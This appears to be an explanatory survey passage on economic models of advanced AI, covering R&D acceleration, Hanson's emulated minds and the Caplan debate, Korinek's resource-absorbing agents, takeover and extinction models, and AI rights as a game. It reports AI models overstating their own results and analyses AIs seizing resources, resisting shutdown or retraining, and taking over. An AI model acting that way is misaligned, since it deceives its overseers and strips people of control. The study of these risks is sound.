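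The chance of an explosion is close to 50%, and measuring efficiency better would resolve most of the uncertainty. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed, so the model omits the economic loop that Davidson and colleagues include, which would make an explosion easier. It also omits the computing power needed for experiments, which could make one harder.

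AI agents are much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeed without help at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, 35% of attempts to launch them, and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that serve models to users. An agent might equal several people at monitoring a training run and less than one person at writing that code, so any single number of human equivalents depends on which tasks the company needs done.

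OpenAI also counts hours of agent work. In October, each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). The researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every core idea to people, whereas agents equivalent to human colleagues should have contributed most of the ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

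A single count of researchers doesn't distinguish research progress that needs deep ideas from progress that needs careful execution. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that made chip software used in the protein-prediction system AlphaFold more than 15% better than the best human versions. Expert engineers thought its strategy resembled that of the best people but was better executed. By contrast, human researchers invented Muon, a new training method that cut the time to train a small language model by 21%.

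### Tests of AI researchers

If human equivalents were a good unit, an AI researcher could replace a human one on a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test this. Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a new training method that would match the gains from one in a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

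The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of invention.

A single invention is a small sample, and some papers may be harder to match than others. But the result fits AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which describes two case studies using the research questions of unpublished papers. Agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

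METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

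METR's finding is strong evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate real improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

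The Epoch AI and METR findings can both be true because the two groups studied different questions. Epoch AI tested whether AI could complete an inventive project without people. METR measured how fast a company improves its models when people and AI work together, and found that staff mostly used AI as an assistant. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic was also using internal models that Epoch AI could not test.

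In Tadepalli's formula, if AI labour is plentiful, research capacity doubles once AI can do about 24% of research tasks. People could still be doing the other 76%, including all the inventive work. A company might therefore double its research output with AI that has never finished a research project alone.

Researchers can also avoid the headcount altogether. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another:

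(algorithms' response to research) × (research's response to AI capability) × (capability's response to better algorithms) > 1.

If the product exceeds 1, AI progress sustains its own acceleration. The middle term is how much more research gets done when AI improves, which a company could measure, and it replaces the count of human equivalents. The paper uses a capability index that combines benchmark scores, and puts the threshold at about 15% more research effort per additional point. A rough calculation from the past two years suggests the present effect is smaller, though it is probably increasing. This approach is less precise than Tadepalli's task model, but it doesn't require deciding how many people an AI system is worth.

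### Agent World and Tool World

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has compared an "Agent World" with a "Tool World". In the first, AI works independently, much like additional workers. In the second, it helps people to do their own work. In a growth model, the difference comes down to two equations, one for labour and one for what makes labour grow:

| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
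| Research labour | R = B × L | R = L + X |
| What makes it grow | Better tools raise B, the output of each person | More chips or better software raise X, the number of AI workers |
| Research labour if no people take part | Zero | X |

L is the number of human researchers. In both worlds, the same equations can describe how research improves technology and how technology, capital and labour produce goods.

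A model that treats AI as a tool can still produce an explosion. If B could rise without limit as technology improved, research would accelerate just as it would with more AI workers. In Tool World, limited human time usually prevents this. People have to choose the questions, read the results and decide what to do next, so each extra tool adds less benefit than the last. In Agent World, a company that doubles its computing power doubles X, at least until it reaches the limits on parallel work that Trammell describes.

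An economy can also combine both worlds. In Tadepalli's model, AI labour adds to human labour on tasks that AI can do, as in Agent World, while other tasks still need people. OpenAI's figures fit this mixture. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, and the company says people remain central to its research.

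In Agent World, "agent" means a system that can work without supervision. The AI workers are not agents in the economist's sense, because X has no utility function and makes no choices.

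## AI as copies of human minds

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked how AI workers would live, what they would want and how they would treat their employers, which are questions that a count of those workers leaves open. He answered them by supposing that the first human-level AIs will be copies of people. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy run by these copies, called emulations or ems. To make one, engineers would scan someone's brain and run a model with the same connections on a computer.

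### Applying social science to ems

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and then applies mainstream findings about people to them, one topic at a time. He reasons that copies of people should behave as people usually do in the same situation. For example, productivity in many jobs peaks in middle age. A company that can copy a worker at any age will choose one near the peak, so Hanson expects most ems to have experienced at least 50 years of life. He treats cities, law, marriage, religion and swearing in the same way.

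Hanson's method only works if ems stay human, so he assumes that brains remain poorly understood and engineers can make only small adjustments to an em's mind. He also assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016) quotes Hanson's estimate that the book will be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and to at least 10% after allowing for the chance that they don't.

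### Why wages fall to the cost of hardware

If running an em (an emulated human mind) costs $10,000 a year and programmers earn $100,000, anyone with a copy of a good programmer can run another and gain up to $90,000 a year. Copies keep entering the market until programmers earn little more than $10,000. Shulman (2010) makes the same argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Population growth also held human wages near subsistence for most of history, but a new em can be added as soon as its hardware is built.

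This result depends on competition as well as copying. If one company owned the only good programmer, it could limit the number of copies and keep the price high. Hanson thinks that once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs, and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Biological humans couldn't live on those wages, so they would depend on their investments.

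Copying also saves on training and rest. Employers can train one em and copy it, or copy a whole team that works well together. They can also make a "spur", a copy that does a short task and then ends. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, and he expects them to do most of the work.

In Hanson's scenario, wages make up a larger share of world income than they do today, whereas labour's share falls towards zero in most models that treat AI as capital. Much of this difference comes from how income is classified. Hanson counts ems' earnings as wages, even though ems spend much of that money on renting hardware, while the capital models treat machines' earnings as income for their owners.

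### A growth model with or without slavery

Hanson had already studied how an economy grows when investors can build workers. He announced a first draft in 1998 as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and later retitled it *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The model covers ems and other AI alike. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, with L = H + U,

where H is human labour, U is the labour of machines that can replace people, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. At first, machine workers cost too much to build, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until these earn the same return as ordinary computers. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

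The growth rate of output is

- before machine workers: (a + αh + γp) ÷ (1 − β − γ)
- with machine workers: (a + (α + γ)p) ÷ (1 − β − γ − α)

where a is the growth rate of technology, h is the growth rate of the human population and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1% and h = 1.5%, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years, so p is about 35%. These values produce the jump from 4.3% to 45% a year. Human labour grows by only 1.5% a year, but with these values the machine workforce more than doubles each year.

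If people insist on having humans perform some services, perhaps because it carries status, growth slows but human wages can recover. If α stays at 0.05 because of such work instead of falling to zero, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise with output.

Investors will pay for a machine worker only if its wages repay them. Hanson notes that the machine could be autonomous and owe a debt for its creation, or an investor could own it outright, and the equations are the same in both cases. When a reader asked why he had assumed slavery, Hanson answered that he hadn't, and that it made no difference to his results. The model also doesn't specify how much people consume. Hanson told another reader that people might do all the consuming, or consume only as much per head as the machines.

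The monthly doubling of the economy in *The Age of Em* is based on two rough estimates. First, machine shops and factories today take about one to three months to produce machines similar in quantity and value to their own. Second, if the next era speeds up growth by about the same factor as farming and industry did, the economy would double every week to every month. Hanson settled on one month, which would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year.

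Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university, called this Hanson's "single craziest claim" in a post on the economics website Econlib. He expects that planning rules, scarce resources and any crucial task that ems do badly would hold back growth, and he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out the earlier jumps to farming and industry.

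Hanson and Caplan both claim more than their evidence supports. Hanson relies on the time a machine shop takes to copy its machines, which is a poor guide to a whole economy because the shop buys its metal, electricity and building from others. Caplan's limit of a doubling in the growth rate rests mostly on a general distrust of extraordinary claims. In standard growth models, including Hanson's own, the growth rate far more than doubles when investors can build labour cheaply.

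### Whether owners would copy the most docile people

Caplan's main objection is that what is true of ordinary workers might be false of most ems. Hanson expects almost all ems to descend from about a thousand people. Caplan asked why owners wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people available, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve their employers without complaint.

Caplan (2016) argued that most people would feel little sympathy for ems, so the law wouldn't protect them. The people who made ems would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. They could run a few dozen copies of one person under threat, learn exactly how much that person can produce, and punish any later copy that produced less. In his view, slave owners in the past offered rewards partly because they lacked this information. On Econlib, he added that docile slaves are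 also cheaper, because owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. He concluded that most ems would probably be slaves "with little human personality". Caplan considers this a good outcome because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

Hanson replied that the best evidence about ems is the most productive people alive today, because a competitive economy would copy workers like them. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he wrote that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like, and asked Caplan to name any who are. None of the dozens of articles he had read on worker productivity favoured robot-like workers or tortured slaves. He also argued that enslaving ems would bring owners little profit, since ems' wages would already be close to the cost of running them.

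Caplan replied in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that this research covers workers who are free to quit. He thinks terror motivates even complex work when workers can't quit, and cites the Soviet scientists who built Stalin's atomic bomb in fear of execution. One successful project is weak evidence for this, because the scientists might have done just as well without the threat.

Hanson then reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*. Owners used pain mainly for simple work that was easy to watch, such as picking cotton, and gave more freedom and rewards to slaves whose jobs needed judgement. He found no data on docility itself, though he reports that buyers in the American South paid more for slaves guaranteed not to run away, which is a similar trait. In personality research, docility correlates with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but more strongly with neuroticism,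 which hurts. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that the review was too quick and that some of its statements are wrong.

Supervising ems would also be difficult. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that if ems think a thousand times faster than people, an owner who checks on them once a day leaves them alone for about three years of their own time. Owners could use other ems as overseers, but then they would have to trust those ems.

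Owners might also change ems after copying them. Alexander worried that employers would give ems the equivalent of perfect stimulants and take control of their reward centres, until they could think about nothing but the task. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks help people work, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and social ties help people get things done. Removing these traits might therefore make an em less productive.

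Hanson makes a good case that typical productive people are not robot-like, but owners need only one person who is both brilliant and docile, whom they can then copy a million times. Hanson accepts a version of this point when he writes that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole slave sector. His best remaining defence is that he expects the first scans to destroy the brain, and successful people at the peak of their careers won't consent to that if they expect to wake up as slaves.

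Selection could also change one trait and leave the rest of a personality unchanged. Shulman argues that competition would favour ems who are willing to be deleted for the good of a group of copies, much as a soldier might die for a country. Their attitude to their own survival would be unusual, but they could still joke, argue and fall in love, and most of what psychologists know about people might still apply to them.

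### The five-page test

Caplan and Hanson argued over how much of the book depends on this disagreement. In June 2016, Caplan wrote that if owners copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. Hanson doubted that docility mattered so much and challenged him to check five random pages.

Caplan limited the draw to the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, which make up three of the book's six parts. A random number generator picked pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he quoted passages from these pages and wrote a verdict under each. He didn't know how to turn the verdicts into a score, but said he was now inclined to call Hanson "only 80% wrong".

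Hanson counted 23 quotations and about 35 claims on the five pages, and didn't know how Caplan had chosen what to quote. He set aside four of the 23, one because Caplan had said he couldn't judge it, one because they disagreed only about a word, and two because he thought Caplan had misread them. Of the other 19 verdicts, 7 were favourable and 12 were not.

| Way of scoring | Share wrong |
|---|---|
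| Caplan's estimate before the test | at least 90% |
| Caplan's impression after it | 80% |
| Hanson's count, 12 of 19 | 63% |
| Hanson's count without the six disagreements about robot-like ems, 6 of 19 | 31% |
| The same six left out of the total as well, 6 of 13 | 46% |

Hanson's 31% assumes that Caplan would have accepted all of the six predictions if he had thought ems were like ordinary people. Leaving those six predictions out of the total avoids that assumption and gives 46%.

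The count of six disagreements that depend on what ems are like is also probably too low. Caplan rejected a prediction about product variety partly because he expected "robot-like ems and fabulously wealthy humans". He also rejected the prediction that people's share of wealth would shrink, because ems own nothing in his scenario. With these two included, eight of the 12 disagreements come from his view of ems as docile slaves. The other four are about cities, innovation and computer security.

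The predictions Caplan accepted are mostly about copying and competition. He agreed that productive teams could spread quickly because owners could copy them whole, and that few people could earn wages competing with ems. He also accepted that the economy would grow much faster, though he took this to mean a few percentage points a year. He mostly rejected predictions about inner life and social ties. He thought that robot-like ems wouldn't form clans with other copies of the same person, worry about life events, build an identity or make excuses to avoid work.

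At least four of the seven favourable verdicts are qualified. Three are "very vague, but ok". In another, Caplan called the hope that ems will let people keep their property basically right if ems are robot-like, but thought that ems as human as Hanson's would turn on people within a year or two. Changing the assumed trait can therefore make a prediction more plausible as well as less plausible.

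The test is a small robustness analysis, which checks whether conclusions hold when one doubtful assumption changes. It shows that many of Hanson's social predictions depend on what ems want, but it doesn't give a reliable percentage for the whole book. All six disagreements that Hanson attributed to robot-like ems fall on two of the five pages, so a different draw of pages could have given a very different score. The draw also left out the physics chapters, whose predictions about cooling pipes and signal speed hardly depend on an em's personality.

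The test also cannot show whose view of ems is right. Caplan worked out what would follow if ems were docile and judged Hanson's predictions against that, but neither economist could observe an em. To settle the question, they would need evidence about which people would volunteer, what the law would allow, and whether docile people can do the most valuable work as well as anyone else.

### What needs only copying and what needs a human mind

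Developers train today's leading AI systems by adjusting a network's internal numbers until it performs well, rather than by copying a human brain. Hanson assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, but AI has advanced much further than brain emulation. Alexander objected in 2016 that engineers usually build something new before they can copy biology. For example, they made cars with combustion engines rather than artificial muscles.

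Hanson's results differ in how much they need from an em:

| Result | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Companies train one worker and copy it, or copy whole teams | Copying |
| The price of labour falls close to running costs | Copying, and competition between sellers |
| The economy grows many times faster | Copying, and machines that can do nearly all work, including building more machines |
| Short-lived copies do most of the work | Copying, and workers who accept being ended |
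| Workers need rest and peak in middle age | A human brain |
| Copies of one person trust each other and form clans | Human psychology |
| Ems respect people's property | Human motives, and shared laws and institutions |

The results that assume only that minds can be copied apply fairly well to trained models. A company can train a model once and run as many copies as its hardware allows. Hanson's wage becomes the price the company charges, which approaches running costs only if rivals sell something similar. His 1998 growth model also applies, because he never specified what kind of mind the machine workers have.

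Results that depend on human psychology can't be applied to trained models without separate evidence about how those models behave. Hanson's main reply to Caplan is also much weaker for trained models, because the habits of the most productive people are good evidence about copies of those people but weaker evidence about a system that isn't a copy of anyone. Caplan's argument about selection is stronger, because a developer can try to train docility directly instead of finding a docile person to copy. Caplan himself expected little practical difference between ems and other AI, since he thought owners would choose robot-like people to copy anyway.

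The most important of these results for people is that ems would respect their property. Hanson hopes that people would live like today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob, partly because everyone relies on the same laws and has ties to someone who is retired. He doesn't consider this safe, even with human-like ems. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing people's property, the chance over one human year would be about 40%, because ems live so fast. After a public debate in October, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson gave a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year, though Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. Even the hope that people would live like retirees needs a new argument if the AIs are trained models, because such models have no human original whose loyalties they could inherit.

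## AI as an agent with its own goals and its own share of output

Korinek models AI without assuming that it has human motives. He describes people and machines in the same terms, none of which refers to a mind. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives every type of entity four properties:

- It absorbs resources.
- It supplies labour.
- It behaves as if it had preferences.
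- Its numbers change by a growth rule: next year's number is this year's number × G(x), where x is what each unit absorbs.

An entity's subsistence level is the x at which G(x) is 1 and its population stays constant. For people this is mostly food and shelter, and for machines it is electricity and parts.

*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) takes its definition of an agent from evolutionary psychology. In this definition, an agent is something people construct in their own minds when they treat an entity as if it had a goal, because this helps them predict what it does. A bee colony, a company or a trading program can therefore be an agent without being conscious. Horses also fit the framework. They lived in symbiosis with people for centuries, until tractors made them useless on farms.

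### Production and the absorption frontier

Korinek's economy produces output from human labour, machine labour and something in fixed supply, such as land or energy:

Y = F(A_h × L_h, A_m × L_m, T),

where L_h and L_m are the two kinds of labour, A_h and A_m are their productivity, and T is the fixed factor. The market-clearing condition is that people and machines between them absorb everything the economy produces:

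X_h + X_m = Y.

The absorption frontier shows how many people and machines the economy can support indefinitely when neither number can rise unless the other falls. Its shape depends on how productive machines are relative to their upkeep.

Suppose output is 10 × √(H + aM), where H is the number of people, M is the number of machines and a is the number of people whose work one machine can do. This is a version of Korinek's example in which land earns half of all income. Each person and each machine needs one unit of output a year. Without machines, the economy supports 100 people.

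If a machine does the work of one person, the economy supports 100 entities of any kind, so every machine takes the place of a person. Machines start to support people only when a is above 2. Below that, adding a machine to the all-human economy raises output by less than the machine's upkeep. If each machine does the work of four people, these combinations are all sustainable:

| People | Machines | Output | Share of land that people own |
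|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 133 | 67 | 200 | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 300 | 56% |
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 0% |

Each person consumes one unit, so the first column is also total human consumption. From the second row to the third, output rises by half while human consumption falls by a quarter. Output is highest in the last row, where there are no people.

The second row shows the largest human population the economy can support. At that population, machines earn exactly their upkeep, and people receive their own wages and all the rent from land. Korinek points out that this can mean either that people own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". The wage is only a quarter of what a person needs, so people live mainly on rent.

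Machines could legally move the economy down the table by buying up land, if they were more patient or more productive than people. They could also do it by outwitting people or by force. Korinek gives computer viruses as an existing example of taking resources outside the market.

An economy of machines alone is possible because the market-clearing condition doesn't require a human buyer. Demand comes from anything that has income and spends it, so companies don't necessarily need human customers, though people sometimes argue that they always will. In the last row, machines earn all the income and use all the output.

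### Three ways for people to survive

Korinek finds that if machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and the human population both fall towards zero, with three exceptions. People survive if machines have no property rights (so that people keep all the rent), if machines have no use for the fixed resources that go into human goods, or if machines need something that only human labour can provide.

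The first exception is stricter than the example requires. If people kept a tenth of the land and machines owned the rest, the economy would support 22 people when a machine does the work of four people, and 50 when it does the work of ten, because rents rise with output. People die out in this example only if they keep losing land. Korinek's suggested policies include reserving some property for people, guaranteeing subsistence incomes and steering technology.

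The example also assumes that people multiply until each has only a subsistence income, which doesn't happen in rich countries. Korinek's framework also allows a fixed population, in which case the gains and losses in the table would change consumption per person rather than the number of people.

### What counts as consumption

Korinek classes household consumption (68% of American GDP in 2018) as human absorption and investment (18%) as machine absorption, and he splits government spending between the two. He thinks this badly understates what machines absorb, because companies record most of their spending on running computers as a business cost, which GDP excludes.

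GDP can change a great deal depending on whether statisticians count AI upkeep as a cost of production or as final consumption. Suppose a data centre sells $100 of services to households and buys $60 of electricity. The electricity is a cost of producing the services, so GDP is $100. Now suppose the AI is legally a person who earns the $100 and spends $60 of it on electricity. Statisticians would count the electricity as final consumption, as they do a worker's lunch, and GDP would be $160. Giving AIs legal personhood could therefore cause a large rise in measured GDP without any change in what the economy produces.

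The strongest reason to represent AI as an agent is to account for its claims on resources. A model that treats AI as capital assigns all income to people, so it can't represent an economy that grows while people as a whole get poorer. Korinek's accounts can, without a theory of what AIs want. A modeller needs to know only how much of output goes to machines and whether people could take it back.

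It is harder to show that this is already happening. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports Korinek's view that companies such as Google and Facebook are the most tangible examples of such agents today. He cites the $20 billion that tech companies spent on server farms in 2018, along with rising programmer wages and land prices in Silicon Valley. But companies seeking profits for their shareholders would build the same server farms and hire the same programmers, so this evidence fits the capital model equally well.

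### A single AI that decides for everyone

Korinek leaves open who chooses the point on the frontier. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) give the choice to one AI. They argue that running companies, governments and armies is also work, and that if people do this work, they will slow down everything else. In their model, explosive growth therefore requires an "AI takeover", after which an AI makes the important decisions and people cannot reverse them.

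This step is open to doubt, because human decisions hold back growth only if the economy needs more of them as it grows. A board that sets a company's aims once a year doesn't have to meet twice as often when output doubles. If people can keep making such decisions without causing much delay, fast growth doesn't require an AI takeover, and the choice between growth and safety is less stark.

After a takeover in Growiec and Prettner's model, the AI chooses consumption C at every date to maximise

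∫ e^(−ρt) u(C) dt, subject to: change in K = Y − C − δK,

where u is utility, ρ is the rate at which the AI discounts the future and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. In the aligned baseline, C is human consumption, so the AI does what a benevolent human planner would do. Nobody faces extinction, and the economy grows about as fast as computers and robots accumulate.

The five failure scenarios each change one part of this problem:

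| Failure | What the AI does | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't care about people | Maximises some other good, such as paperclips | They die immediately |
| Its goal is too narrow | Values some human consumption but leaves out an essential, such as fresh water | They die once it can produce one without the other |
| Its goal is too wide | Also values something lethal, such as an addictive new drug | They die once it produces enough of it |
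| Its goal is fixed too early | Ignores dangers that build up as the economy grows | Extinction is certain eventually |
| It stops working | Alters itself to feel rewarded without doing anything, for example | They must rebuild alone and may not survive |

The delayed failures can happen to an AI that starts out aligned, if people can't correct its goals later. Growiec and Prettner call such an AI non-corrigible. Their probability of doom is

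P(AI arrives) × P(takeover) × [P(misaligned) + P(aligned) × P(non-corrigible)].

If all of these probabilities were 50%, doom would have a probability of 19%.

Even an aligned AI needs a rule for combining people's welfare. An AI that maximised total welfare might choose an enormous population living barely tolerable lives, while one that maximised average welfare might choose a very small population.

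### How much risk the planner accepts

Growiec and Prettner then ask whether a planner who cares only about people should build the AI. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year for ever. With one, it grows much faster but people may die out. These are the results when AI raises growth to 30% and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year:

| | Utility has a ceiling | Utility has no ceiling |
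|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | About 1 in 87,000 | 45% |
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | 379 years after takeover | 42 years after takeover |
| Risk that builds up with consumption | Never acceptable | Acceptable if it builds up slowly |

Growiec and Prettner consider the first column more realistic, and in that column the planner usually prefers not to build the AI. The result reverses if utility can rise without limit, because vast wealth can then make up for a large risk of extinction.

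The figure of 1 in 87,000 deserves less trust than the general conclusion. The published results imply that people in the model start out consuming 47,000 times the subsistence level, a number that looks like an annual income in dollars. At that level they already have 99.998% of the maximum possible utility, so AI can add almost nothing. Under the same formula, the planner would accept a risk of about 1% if people today consumed 50 times the subsistence level, and about 5% if they consumed 10 times that level. In either case, the planner would still refuse a risk of 10–25%, the range of estimates that Growiec and Prettner attribute to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who lead companies building such systems.

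Even when utility has no ceiling, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Because consumption grows by 30% a year, it would return to its starting level in about seven years even with this sacrifice.

### From many copies to one decision-maker

A singleton is a single decision-maker that controls the whole economy or world. Growiec and Prettner expect one for two reasons. Software can be copied perfectly at no cost, so one AI could run on all the world's hardware. And if several AIs started out together, small differences in intelligence would grow as each improved itself, until one dominated the others.

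Copies of an AI don't necessarily act as a single decision-maker. Two copies that each want to keep themselves running may compete for the same server, and two companies can use copies of one model to negotiate against each other. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also treats all AIs as one player, but on the condition that the copies have identical goals and can coordinate. Copies could have identical goals if the goal is about the world, such as finding as many prime numbers as possible, but not if each copy's goal refers to itself.

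The second reason holds only if the leader pulls further ahead. That depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, whether rivals can copy the leader's improvements, and whether the leader can obtain chips and power stations that others own.

Growiec and Prettner think people would still do badly if several AIs shared power. But a model of that case would need to include prices and bargaining between AIs, and people might be useful allies to some of them. A model with a single objective function can't represent such bargaining or alliances.

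### From a goal to a demand for resources

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help it achieve almost any final goal. Korinek relies on this idea, known as instrumental convergence, and so do Growiec and Prettner.

The argument is strong for goals that can never be finished, such as finding as many primes as possible, because the AI can always use another chip. It is weaker for goals that can be completed. An AI that has to design one vaccine has no use for a second power station once the design is finished. It might still want spare resources to make success more certain, but each addition helps less than the last, so a small disadvantage or a rule against acquiring more could stop it.

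Growiec and Prettner assume that the AI can never have enough of the good it values. Its utility always rises with more of that good, and it plans for an infinite future. Economists wrote this formula to describe households that save. If paperclips replace household consumption, the formula describes an AI that keeps investing to make more paperclips.

The main objection to modelling AI as an agent with its own goals is that the modeller supplies the goal, and the alarming result follows from it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses agents that can plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little human oversight. Such a system could still have no goals beyond what its owner asked for.

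Growiec and Prettner can reply that they only claim to show what happens if an AI has such a goal, and that one powerful system with an open-ended goal would be enough to cause the failure scenarios. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't show that those scenarios are likely. Korinek's definition of an agent suggests that a modeller should give an AI its own goal only if that goal predicts the AI's behaviour better than its owner's instructions do. This test is practical because researchers can measure the preferences of AI systems.

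### Trade or war between people and AIs

Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, ask whether people could live safely alongside capable AIs whose goals differ from theirs. They model the two sides as players in a game. Under current law, AI systems are property, so an owner can switch off or retrain any system with unwanted goals, and the AI has reason to prevent this. "Attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for people includes shutting the AI down. The first number in each cell is what people get, and the second is what AIs get:

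| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000. A promise not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

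Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then sell a vaccine design in return for computing power, and courts could enforce a deal of that size. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking. Peace becomes a stable outcome, though mutual attack remains one too, because neither side wants to trade while the other attacks. Fines could also deter AIs that own property.

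Whether repeated trade makes peace the better choice depends on how much each side discounts future trades. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each side values the next trade 1% less than the present one, an endless series of trades is worth only 300, so no number of trades would make peace the better choice. For peace to be better with their numbers, the discount per trade must be below 0.06%. Frequent trades or fast-growing gains could meet that condition.

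Peace also requires that nobody knows when trading will end. If people expect AIs to have no further use for them by a certain date, people have a reason to attack before then. AIs that foresee this have a reason to attack even earlier.

### Whether AIs want what contracts offer

The result also depends on what AIs value:

| What the AI wants | Gain from attacking | Gain from trading | Effect of rights |
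|---|---|---|---|
| Ever more computing power | Large | Large | They can make peace worthwhile |
| A limited result it can already achieve | Small | Small | They make little difference |
| Something nobody can sell it, such as control of governments | Large | Small | They fail |

Salib and Goldstein's examples are all of the first kind. In their model, an AI is dangerous because it wants resources, and it is willing to trade for the same reason. An AI of the third kind would be just as dangerous, but property and contracts would give it little reason to stay peaceful.

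Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights stop protecting people once people have nothing AIs value, but they expect human work to stay valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return she could do herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better.

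This works if chips are the scarce resource, because people don't need AI chips to live, but it fails if energy is scarce. People use energy too, so an AI would do better to take the energy and do the work itself. Salib and Goldstein's requirement is close to Korinek's second way for people to survive, in which machines have no use for the fixed resources that human goods require.

Even when trade continues, people may not earn enough from it to live on. In *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, an interview for the American think tank AEI, Korinek notes that comparative advantage implies that both sides can gain from trade, but doesn't guarantee that either can live on what it earns. In the example economy, people can always find work, but if each machine does the work of four people, their wage never exceeds a quarter of what they need once machines are numerous enough to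 pay for themselves.

In Korinek's model, people are safest when machines own nothing, because machines with property can buy the land that people live on. Salib and Goldstein reach the opposite conclusion, that people are safest when AIs can own property, because AIs without it have nothing to lose by attacking. Korinek's advice suits AIs that people can reliably control, since giving those AIs property would create rival owners for little benefit. Salib and Goldstein's advice suits AIs that people can no longer control but could still hurt in a fight. They would grant AIs rights before that stage, to show that people intend to cooperate, but would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely. People would then have to enforce those limits against AIs that were growing richer.

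## AI as a population shaped by selection

Some economists model AI systems as a population without goals, like bacteria in a dish, and ask which kinds multiply fastest. A system that directs slightly more resources towards copies of itself will become more common, whether or not it has goals.

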